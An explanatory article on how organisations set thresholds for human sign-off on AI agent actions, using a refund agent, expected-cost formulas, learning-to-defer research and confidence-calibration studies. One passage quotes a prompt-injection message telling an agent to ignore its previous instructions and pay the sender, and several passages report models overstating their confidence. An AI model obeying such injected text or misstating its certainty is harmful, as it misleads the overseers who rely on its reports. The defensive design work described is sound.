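# How organisations decide which AI actions need human sign-off

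## What a human-intervention threshold is and who sets it

A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refund requests has to decide which refunds the agent may pay by itself and which must wait for an employee. The rule that separates the two is called a human-intervention threshold. Any organisation that lets an AI system act has one, whether the system pays money, declines loans, orders stock or changes software. The threshold may be unwritten. For example, if an agent has unrestricted access to the payment system, the threshold is effectively so high that no refund needs an employee's approval.

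OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an AI agent as a system that can plan, decide and act towards a goal within limits that people set. A refund agent, for example, reads the customer's message, looks up the order and calls a payment tool. People also need to set limits for predictive models, which only score cases. A model that gives each refund request a probability of fraud moves no money until someone sets a threshold that connects its score to an action.

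The retailer in this example is the deploying organisation, or deployer, and the developer is the organisation that trained the model. An employee's approval before the money leaves is a sign-off. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person, either under a fixed rule or when the system requests it.

### The forms a threshold takes

A money limit is the easiest threshold to write down. In the Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the reader sets up a refund tool with a one-line rule that permits refunds below $1,000. A test request for $500 goes through and one for $2,000 fails. The check sits at a gateway between the agent and the payment tool, outside the agent's own code, so it applies however the agent reasons. But it covers only one request at a time, so ten refunds of $900 to the same customer would all pass.

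A confidence cut-off uses the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The agent might pay when its confidence score is at least 0.95 and pass all other cases to an employee. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives the example of KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model, in which the robot requests human input when its confidence falls below a safety threshold. A cruder kind of threshold counts failures. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends limiting an agent's retries, so that a customer whose request the agent has misunderstood several times reaches a person.

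Some deployers prefer to list types of action. OpenAI recommends rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects can be reversed, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It says actions such as cancelling an order, authorising a large refund or making a payment should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

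A statute or regulator can set the threshold by requiring a person to make a decision, however high the AI's confidence score is. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, distinguishes three situations: an agent can route packages by fixed rules without help, it can flag an unusual shipping return for a person to review, and a person must make the final decision in some legal, regulatory or ethical matters.

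In practice these forms combine. Another AWS example joins identity to money: only the agent with the username "refund-agent" may process refunds, and only below $500. A fuller rule for the retailer, with invented figures, might run in this order:

1. Refuse any refund to a card or account other than the one the customer paid with.
2. Hold any refund of $200 or more for an employee.
3. Hold any refund on a product that the customer says caused an injury.
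4. Hold any refund where the agent's confidence score is below 0.95.
5. Pay the rest.

The order matters. A request for $5,000 to a stranger's account should fail at the first line and never take up an employee's time.

### Act, hold or refuse

Under the retailer's rule, the agent acts, the system holds the action for a person to decide, or the system refuses it. Deployers easily confuse holding with refusing, because the agent does not pay in either case. In the AWS tutorial, the system refuses the $2,000 request and does not notify an employee. A customer with a valid claim for $2,000 would get nothing unless the retailer built a separate way to reach a person.

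Refusal is appropriate for requests that no reviewer should approve. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore all its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender's account. Safety checks examine the message first. If they classify it as unsafe, the system tells the customer that it cannot process the message and does not run the refund function.

A hold is more complex because the software has to pause the agent before the action takes effect, send the case to a reviewer and wait for an answer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide to good practice, recommends giving the reviewer the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences along with the proposed action. If the reviewer never answers, the guide's options are to notify a second reviewer, pass the case to management or fall back on a safe default,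 typically blocking the action. An unanswered hold therefore usually ends as a refusal, and a retailer with too few reviewers may turn down valid claims without anyone deciding to.

### Forms of human oversight

A threshold determines whether a person intervenes before an action. People can also intervene while the system is running, after the action, or by overseeing the system as a whole. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, an expert group set up by the European Commission gave three of these arrangements their common names: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

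In the strict sense, a human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people there must sign off on any transaction an agent initiates, on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes the expert group's looser definition, the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A capability that nobody uses would meet that definition, so a deployer's claim to have a human in the loop means little until the deployer specifies who approves what.

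With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Cognizant is moving more of its processes to this arrangement as its trust in the agents grows. The system flags transactions outside its scope, and sometimes a second agent checks for them and calls for a person.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) treats a human intervention as a temporary change, after which the system carries on. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause an automatic parking manoeuvre until they have passed. A plant operator who receives an alert about a failing pump can reject the alert, or adjust the threshold itself by raising the level of pressure fluctuation that counts as a defect.

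A stop switch ends the whole process. If the retailer's log shows hundreds of refunds going to one bank account, a manager can cut the agent's access to the payment tool. This also delays every honest customer's refund, so a stop switch is a poor substitute for a way to correct single cases.

Human in command means that people have authority over the system as a whole and decide whether to use it, when and for what. The retailer's managers exercise this authority when they stop the agent from handling any refunds on recalled products. The last of Cheng and colleagues' four proposed stages of autonomy relies largely on this kind of oversight, with agents working independently and people keeping control of policy.

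An appeal takes place after the agent has acted. For example, a customer whose claim the agent refused can ask an employee to review it, and the employee can reverse the decision. Appeals correct only the errors that someone has a reason to report, and a customer who received $150 too much will not report it. And some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record, cannot be reversed.

One deployer can combine all of these forms of oversight. Under the retailer's rule, refunds of $200 or more have a human in the loop, while smaller ones may have a human on the loop and an appeal route. The European guidelines state that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals.

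Standing approvals fall between the two arrangements. An employee might approve a pattern once, such as refunds under $50 for parcels the carrier records as lost, and later matching cases would go through without a new request. AWS accepts this for routine operations but points out that a person then exercises judgement when granting the approval instead of in each case. It advises deployers to keep each approval narrow and revocable, and never to approve all future operations of a given type.

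### Who has a hand in the threshold

The model's developer is the first to influence the threshold. Training affects how readily a model asks for help, refuses a request or continues, and the developer's tools come with default settings. OpenAI's kit for building agents, for example, defaults to what the company calls optimistic execution, in which the agent works while safety checks run and is interrupted if one fails. This is a reasonable way to save time on a chat reply, but a retailer that wants the check finished before money moves has to make the payment step wait.

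The software vendor decides which settings exist. On AWS's platform, once the deployer switches enforcement on, the gateway denies every action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. The rule language in the tutorial can only permit or forbid, so a deployer that wants to hold a refund for approval must add that step with another AWS feature. One option, user confirmation, shows the application's user the proposed function and its values and asks for a yes or no. This works when the user is the right person to approve the action, but in the refund case the user is the customer who wants the money, so the retailer needs a separate reviewer.

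Regulators set minimum requirements, which deployers may exceed. They also publish guidance that lets deployers choose the threshold. Singapore's framework for AI agents, announced by the country's digital ministry (MDDI) in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to limit agents' powers and define significant checkpoints that require human approval. Fintech News Singapore adds that the checkpoints apply especially to irreversible actions such as making payments. A retailer following this guidance could require approval for every refund or only for large ones.

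The deployer makes most of the decision about where to set the threshold and bears the consequences. It alone knows what the agent is for, what a wrong refund costs and which employees have time to review. A retailer that adopts a vendor's default threshold without examining it is still making that choice. Under Singapore's framework, deployers should remain accountable for what their agents decide and do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* notes the further task of clarifying how risk and obligations divide between the deployer and outside parties such as model developers.

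"The deployer" is also several people with different interests. The customer-service manager wants short queues, the finance department wants few wrong payments, and the lawyers want a record. Leiva advises naming one person who is responsible for the decisions and can stop the system without penalty. Many firms have not settled who is responsible. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

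Formal arrangements for governing AI agents are still uncommon. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately, and 21% reported a mature model for governing them. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Both percentages are of all companies surveyed, so they can't be used to work out how many of the firms that use agents govern them well. The respondents were also rating their own employers. The usage figure is probably more out of date than the governance figure, since 74% expected at least moderate use within two years.

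### Why no single number fits every firm

If refunds above $200 needed human sign-off, nearly every refund would go through automatically at a shop that sells phone cases, and nearly every one would be held for review at a furniture dealer. Published guidance accordingly sets no standard figure. OpenAI refers to "large refunds" without giving an amount. AWS uses $1,000 in one example and $500 in another. Its guide to human approval lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter review, although the agent in its tutorial can pay $999 without approval. The dollar figures illustrate how the software works and are not evidence that $1,000 is a safe limit for any organisation.

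Firms that do similar work also disagree. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56% already let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Differences in who answered may partly explain such a steep fall in one month, but even in July a quarter of respondents were outside that group.

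Thresholds differ because they depend on several factors. The system's confidence matters because it can separate the cases that the agent usually gets right from those it does not. Possible harm matters because a wrong $2,000 refund loses more than a wrong $20 refund, even at equal confidence, and because some losses are permanent. The quality of the reviewers matters because an employee who approves everything adds delay and stops no errors. A mistake can also damage the deployer's reputation, for instance when a customer publishes the exchange, and so cost far more than the sum refunded. Competition, by contrast, favours fast answers and small review teams. A deployer can use these factors to work out whether a review prevents more expected loss than it costs, but a review required by law remains mandatory even when it does not. In finance, the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices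 of June 2026 would likewise have firms fit human oversight to the materiality, risk and autonomy of each use, with no common figure.

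## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes a refund and the retailer must decide whether an employee checks it first. The retailer can compare what it expects to lose if the agent pays at once with what it expects to lose if an employee reviews the refund. The comparison needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that the proposed refund is right.
- L is the loss if a wrong refund goes through.
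- c is the cost of a review, including the delay.
- d is the catch rate, the share of wrong refunds that the reviewer stops.
- f is the share of right refunds that the reviewer wrongly blocks.
- M is the loss from each such block, for example when the customer stops buying.

L often differs from the size of the refund. It is lower if the retailer can recover some mistaken payments, and higher if a mistake attracts fraudsters. A retailer that counts only its own losses also leaves out any harm a wrong decision does to the customer.

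If the agent pays at once, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With a review, the retailer pays c on every refund, still loses L on the wrong refunds that the reviewer misses, and loses M on the right ones that the reviewer blocks:

c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfM

The review pays when this total is smaller than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)dL > c + pfM

The left side is the loss that the reviewer can be expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's wrongful blocks. If the reviewer never blocks a right refund, f is zero and the condition becomes a cut-off for p:

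p < 1 − c/(dL)

### The refund agent in numbers

The following figures are invented. A review takes six minutes of an employee's time, which costs $3.50. Holding the refund for those six minutes costs another $0.50 in follow-up messages and lost goodwill, so the total cost of a review, c, is $4. The reviewer stops eight in ten wrong refunds.

| Loss from a wrong refund (L) | Loss prevented per wrong refund reviewed (dL) | Review when p is below |
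|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4 | no review pays |
| $20 | $16 | 0.75 |
| $200 | $160 | 0.975 |
| $5,000 | $4,000 | 0.999 |

Below $5, even a refund that is certain to be wrong is not worth checking, because the review costs more than it can save.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds with L = $200 and is 95% likely to be right on each. If the agent pays them all, the retailer can expect 50 mistakes and a loss of $10,000. If an employee reviews them all, the reviews cost $4,000 and the ten mistakes the employee misses cost $2,000, so the retailer is $4,000 better off. If the agent is 99% likely to be right, the same $4,000 of reviewing prevents eight mistakes that would have cost $1,600, so the retailer should let the agent pay without review.

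Wrongful blocks lower the cut-off to (dL − c)/(dL + fM). If the reviewer blocks one valid refund in 20 and each block costs $60 in lost business, the cut-off for L = $200 falls from 0.975 to 0.957. For L = $20 it falls further, from 0.75 to 0.63, because a wrongful block costs $60 but a caught mistake saves only $20.

A poor reviewer also lowers the cut-off, which a deployer can easily mistake for a sign that the agent has become more reliable. Suppose the employee approves almost everything and stops only one wrong refund in five. With d = 0.2 and L = $200, the cut-off is 0.90. The retailer should then pay a refund with p = 0.95 without review, though it would have held that refund for a better reviewer. On the 1,000 refunds above, the retailer loses $10,000 without review and $12,000 with it.

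The lower cut-off means only that this review costs more than it saves. The retailer still has a $10,000 problem and needs other controls for it, such as an automatic check against the carrier's delivery record or a smaller refund limit. It could also train the reviewer or stop using the agent for these refunds. The formula compares only paying now with paying after a review, and another option may be better than both.

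A retailer can also work out what share of mistakes a reviewer must catch for a review to break even. That share is c/((1 − p)L), which is 0.4 for these refunds. If the retailer has never measured what share its reviewers catch, it doesn't know whether they catch enough.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The cut-off extends an old result in pattern recognition. C. K. Chow had worked on character-recognition machines, which can reject a character instead of naming it when its identity is too uncertain. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting and the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule: reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an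 error is relative to a rejection.

If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, Chow's threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers with c = 0.2. The machine answers when one of the two is more than 80% likely and rejects otherwise, so it does the same thing at 88% as at 96%. A deployer therefore needs confidence scores to be accurate near the cut-off, while errors in scores far from it do little harm.

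The retailer's formula reduces to Chow's rule when the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0) and c/L is the cost of a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection cost vary by case. That suits refunds, since an employee can confirm a lost parcel in a minute but may need an hour to check an injury claim.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, put the reasoning in a more general form. The decision-maker lists the cost of each decision in each possible case, weights those costs by the probability of each case, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. A card company can therefore be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and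 earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. On these figures, the company should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $2,000 payment once it passes about 3%.

Elkan also found an error in the cost table of a published set of German loan data. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan holds the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same cost. The table mixed a missed profit with an actual loss. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it counted a stopped $200 refund once as a loss avoided and again as money earned. Elkan advises measuring every cost and benefit from the position before the decision.

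He also recommends training the model on the data as they are, then applying the costs to the probabilities it produces. A deployer who does this can change L or c without retraining the model.

Chow's rule doesn't account for the reviewer's mistakes, and a single catch rate treats the reviewer as equally good at every case. A reviewer may be weakest where the model is also weak, for instance on skilfully forged receipts. Learning to defer addresses this by training the routing rule on the reviewer's errors. The training data contain the right answer to each past case and the reviewer's answer. The system learns from these a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which decides when to pass a case to the reviewer.

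*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard way to train a model to defer to a reviewer. The developer adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the right answer on every case, and raises the score of "defer" only on cases that the reviewer got right. In use, the model defers when "defer" scores at least as high as every ordinary answer. In the ideal case, this means it defers when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model is 70% likely to be right about a receipt and the reviewer 60%, the model handles the case itself, whereas a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.75 would send it to the reviewer.

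This version leaves out the price of the reviewer's time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes a consultation fee, so asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss on that case exceeds the fee. This is the same as the retailer's condition, except that the reviewer's skill varies from case to case.

Reviewers' accuracy also varies over a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the retailer's terms, f rose from 17% to 28%. Mou and colleagues built a router that tracks whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases, and it beat ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. They simulated the experts, although for the image task they took the changes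 in accuracy from real annotators. The experiments show that a router can exploit such changes, but the gain with real reviewers remains unknown.

Learning to defer can also make a system worse. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports a test on the Covertype data set in which five other models served as the experts. Perfect routing among them would have given 94.6% accuracy, against 84.8% for the best single expert. Yet all but one of the methods did worse than the classifier alone, and the competing methods deferred too often. A retailer with a few hundred reviewed refunds is probably better off with the simple formula and a separate catch rate for each type of refund.

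### When there are more cases than reviewers

The formula assumes that a reviewer is available whenever a review is worth its cost. If the retailer's employees cannot check every such refund, it should rank them by expected net benefit, which is (1 − p)dL − c − pfM, and have employees start with the highest and continue until they run out of time. The table uses c = $4, d = 0.8 and f = 0.

| Refund | p | L | Net benefit of a review |
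|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | $20 | $4.00 |
| B | 0.70 | $20 | $0.80 |
| C | 0.90 | $200 | $12.00 |
| D | 0.96 | $200 | $2.40 |
| E | 0.99 | $5,000 | $36.00 |

All five reviews are worth more than they cost. An employee with twelve minutes left, enough for two of them, should check E and C, for a net benefit of $48. Sorting by confidence alone would put A and B first, and reviewing those two is worth $4.80. If some reviews take longer than others, the retailer should rank them by net benefit per minute. A one-hour review worth $36 should come after three 20-minute reviews worth $15 each.

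How an organisation chooses which cases to review can matter more than how many it reviews. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares ways of choosing which pixels a person should check after a model has outlined structures in an image. With one method of estimating uncertainty, a single cut-off sent 33.4% of the pixels to review and removed 26.5% of the error. A score that combined the uncertainty estimate with the model's confidence sent only 10.9% to review and removed 48.8% of the error. The size of the gain may not carry over to decisions as different as refunds, but a deployer can run the same comparison on its own past cases before it hires more reviewers.

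A longer queue raises c because customers wait longer. If ten refunds arrive together for one employee, who needs six minutes for each, the tenth customer waits an hour. At $0.50 for every six minutes, that wait costs $5, so c for the tenth refund is $8.50 instead of $4. The cut-off falls from 0.975 to 0.947 for L = $200, and from 0.75 to 0.47 for L = $20. Waiting costs $27.50 in total for the ten refunds, compared with $5 if the employee had been free when each arrived. Every refund in the queue also delays the ones that arrive later. If the system holds eleven refunds an hour for review and the employee clears ten, eight are still waiting after an eight-hour day, and the backlog grows every day.

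*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for a language model that can defer questions to a queue of human experts. The cut-off has the same form as the retailer's, one minus the cost of deferring divided by the cost of an error. The cost of deferring includes the congestion that each case causes, so the cut-off falls as the queue lengthens. In the main experiments an error cost 1 and a review 0.25, which would give a cut-off of 0.75 if reviews were instant. But a question arrived in every round, and the experts had only a 35% chance of clearing one. With a small waiting cost added, the best cut-off was never above 0.69, even when the queue was empty. The paper assumes that experts are always right, and the cut-off would be lower still if they made mistakes.

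Their results also show how much the calculation depends on p. On medical questions, the model's confidence score was nearly uninformative. The larger of two models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. A policy that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best policy that learned from the experts' answers. The face-value policy was competitive on mathematics questions, where the score tracked accuracy better.

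A system that learns from experts receives the correct answer only for the cases it defers to them. If it relies on the model too early, it stops collecting the evidence needed to correct its policy. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the model's accuracy is low until enough reviews show otherwise, so the system defers more cases at the start.

A full schedule can also reduce the catch rate. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. They trained a router that counts the cases a person has already handled and keeps the total within set limits. In tests with simulated reviewers who warm up and then tire, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same automation rate. The simulated reviewers followed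 an assumed fatigue curve, so a deployer would have to measure how quickly its own employees tire. Still, filling every available hour with reviews may prevent less loss than the ranking suggests.

### Where expected cost misleads

The calculation needs a figure for L, but some losses have no credible price. Nobody can say how much a retailer loses when its customers come to believe that no person reads their complaints. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from Santander AI Lab, lists four costs that ordinary calculations of the return on automation miss: the loss of employees' unwritten knowledge, weaker recovery from failures, exposure to future regulation and damage to public trust. The paper applies its method to whole job roles.

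Under the protocol, automating a role must first promise a net benefit of at least 15%. The role must then score below 0.70 on each of the four risks, so a large saving cannot make up for a high risk. A British loan-approval role scores about 0.85 on regulatory exposure, so the protocol keeps a person supervising the AI. Experts inside the lab set the scores and weights using their own judgement, and the cases are stylised. The protocol still relies on guesswork, but it shows the risk estimates separately instead of combining them into a single dollar figure.

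A deployer can sometimes decide whether to require a review without estimating the loss from a wrong action, by calculating the break-even loss, c/((1 − p)d), above which a review is worth its cost. If the AI's action is right with probability p = 0.99, a review costs c = $4, and the reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d = 0.8, the break-even loss is $500. A manager who cannot estimate the loss from a mishandled injury claim can still be confident that the loss exceeds $500.

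Expected loss is a poor guide when a single loss could close the firm. Suppose each action by an agent carries a one in 10 million chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $1 per action, and a reviewer would prevent 80 cents of it, so a $4 review costs more than it saves on average. But a firm with $2 million in the bank that takes 100,000 such actions a year has about a 1% chance each year of a loss that closes it. The firm also cannot verify an error rate of one in 10 million from the few thousand cases it has checked.

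Permanent harm creates a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. A retailer that underestimates the cost of a mistaken refund can raise L after the first few mistakes, and it may recover some of the money. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, correcting L afterwards won't help that customer.

The formula also applies to each case separately, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 small refunds a week, with p = 0.999 and L = $20. Reviewing them all would cost $40,000 a week. If the mistakes are independent, the retailer loses about $200 a week without review. Suppose instead that a faulty price feed makes every refund wrong in one week out of 1,000, and that all refunds are right in the other weeks. The average p is still 0.999 and the expected weekly loss is still $200, but the bad week costs $200,000.

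Checking all 10,000 refunds would still be a poor use of money. Checking 20 early each week costs $80 and would almost certainly expose a fault that affects every refund, unless the reviewer cannot spot that error. If the retailer then stops the agent before most of the refunds have gone out, the sample pays for itself. The formula leaves out this benefit, which comes from what one review reveals about thousands of other cases.

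A common reply to these problems is that hard limits should override expected cost. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, defines risk as impact multiplied by one minus confidence, which resembles (1 − p)L. On that measure alone, a high enough confidence score could justify automating an action of any severity. Sarker therefore adds a cap on impact that applies at every level of confidence, and rules out any decision that breaks a binding rule, however large its expected benefit. The framework has been tested only in simulations with synthetic decisions, so the case for the cap rests on this reasoning.

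In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose defining in advance what an agent may do without approval. In their travel example, the agent may hold a new fare by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200. Everything else goes to a person. They also require limits on sequences of actions, since steps that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For the retailer, a daily cap on total refunds per customer would stop the ten $900 refunds that each fall under a $1,000 limit, and a cap on the agent's total payments would limit the damage from the faulty price feed.

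The deployer would then apply the hard limits first and use expected cost to decide which of the remaining actions to review. If a hard limit makes the retailer review every refund with L = $200, and the agent is 99.9% likely to be right, each review costs $4 and prevents 16 cents of expected loss. That may be reasonable protection against a repeated fault, although reviewing a small sample would often give the same protection for less. Each of these reviews also takes six minutes that the employee could have spent on a refund where a review would save more than it costs.

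## Measuring how sure the system is

The retailer's calculation depends on p, the probability that a proposed refund is right. Nobody can observe p for a single refund. The retailer has only a confidence score from software, and it must use past cases to check how closely that score tracks p.

### Where confidence scores come from

A classifier, such as a model that sorts refund requests into valid and fraudulent, outputs a probability for each class. This score comes with the answer, so getting it takes no extra work, but it is often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which deep neural networks were routinely more certain than they were accurate. The score also covers only the question the classifier was trained on, so a 0.97 probability that a refund request is valid doesn't account for the chance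 that the agent refunds the wrong amount.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. A developer can turn these probabilities into a confidence score, for instance by taking their average or the lowest one. This needs no extra call to the model, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of commercial models often withhold the probabilities. Token probabilities reflect the wording as well as the content, so a model that could phrase the same correct decision in five ways splits the probability between them and looks unsure.

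The developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the number may carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to a mismatch inside the model. The model has a well-calibrated internal signal of its accuracy, but the stated number comes from a different signal that is almost unrelated to it. Models also favour round numbers. If an agent only ever states 90, 95 or 100, cut-offs of 96 and 99 let through the same refunds.

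Another method is to run the same request several times and measure how often the answers agree. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten measures of this kind with the confidence that agents stated at the end of a single run. On two of three sets of research questions, the stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer, as they sometimes did on Saketos and colleagues' medical questions. A retailer using this method must also keep the agent away from the payment tool until all the runs have finished, so that it doesn't make the same payment more than once.

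A separate model can check a proposed action and estimate whether it is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge code changes written by another copy of the same model. An ordinary check cost $0.23 per change. Instructing the checker to look for bugs raised the cost to $0.52 and made the estimates more realistic, though still too high. Adding more checkers may help less than a deployer expects, because different models can make the same mistakes. When three models from different companies predicted success or failure before any code was written, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

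No source of confidence scores is best in every setting, so a deployer has to compare the sources on its own cases. Li and colleagues found stated confidence more informative than token probabilities in models of 27 billion parameters or more, while *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports the opposite for small models.

### Calibration and why it matters

A score is calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that 98% of the refunds scored 0.98 are correct. Suppose only 93% of them are. They still pass the 0.975 cut-off that the cost formula gives for L = $200, c = $4 and d = 0.8. Paying them without review costs an average of $14 each in mistakes, which is 7% of $200. Reviewing them would cost $6.80 each, with $4 for the review and $2.80 for the mistakes the reviewer misses. The retailer therefore loses an extra $7.20 per refund because the score overstated the system's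 accuracy.

The most common measure is expected calibration error. The analyst groups cases by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of cases. Suppose 600 refunds have an average score of 0.98 and are right 93% of the time, and another 400 have an average score of 0.80 and are right 82% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. Paying the 600 refunds without review still costs $4,320 more than reviewing them, even though this error seems small. The calibration error also depends on how the analyst groups the cases.

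Overconfidence is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here it is 0.022, because the 400 underconfident scores offset some of the overconfidence in the other 600. The Brier score avoids this offsetting and doesn't require grouping the scores. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

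Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If an agent is right on 95% of refunds and scores every one of them 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't tell which refunds to review. Researchers measure how well scores separate right cases from wrong ones with a statistic called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

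Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. The retailer can replace each score with the accuracy it has observed at that score, so that 0.98 becomes 0.93, or fit a smooth curve to do the same thing. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling, which fits such a curve, cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex as a checker from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve keeps the cases in the same order, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Since just 35% of the code changes worked, most of the corrected scores would have to be near 0.35. These scores would be well calibrated, but almost no change would score high enough to accept without human sign-off.

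### What recent tests found

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess fell within a given range. For the narrowest range, they stated 34%, but just under 10% of the guesses fell within it. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident. A retailer that checks calibration on routine lost-parcel claims should therefore expect worse results on unusual ones.

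Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, and one human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, although it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk on a particular day, so the scores would not carry over to refunds. The spread between models is still a reason to measure again before replacing one model with a cheaper one.

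*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the retailer's case. The study ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks. The agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. The τ-bench results are encouraging for refund agents, but they come from only 26 tasks, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

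An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, which left 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved measured calibration more than almost anything else, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. The retailer faces the same problem if the employees who label its past refunds make mistakes.

### Choosing a cut-off from past cases

To set a cut-off, the retailer needs a sample of past refunds that someone has carefully marked right or wrong. The sample must include refunds that the agent paid without review, or the retailer will have no labels for the high scores.

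The retailer then sorts the sample by score. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the automation rate and the error rate among the refunds it would automate. The invented figures below are for 10,000 refunds with L = $200.

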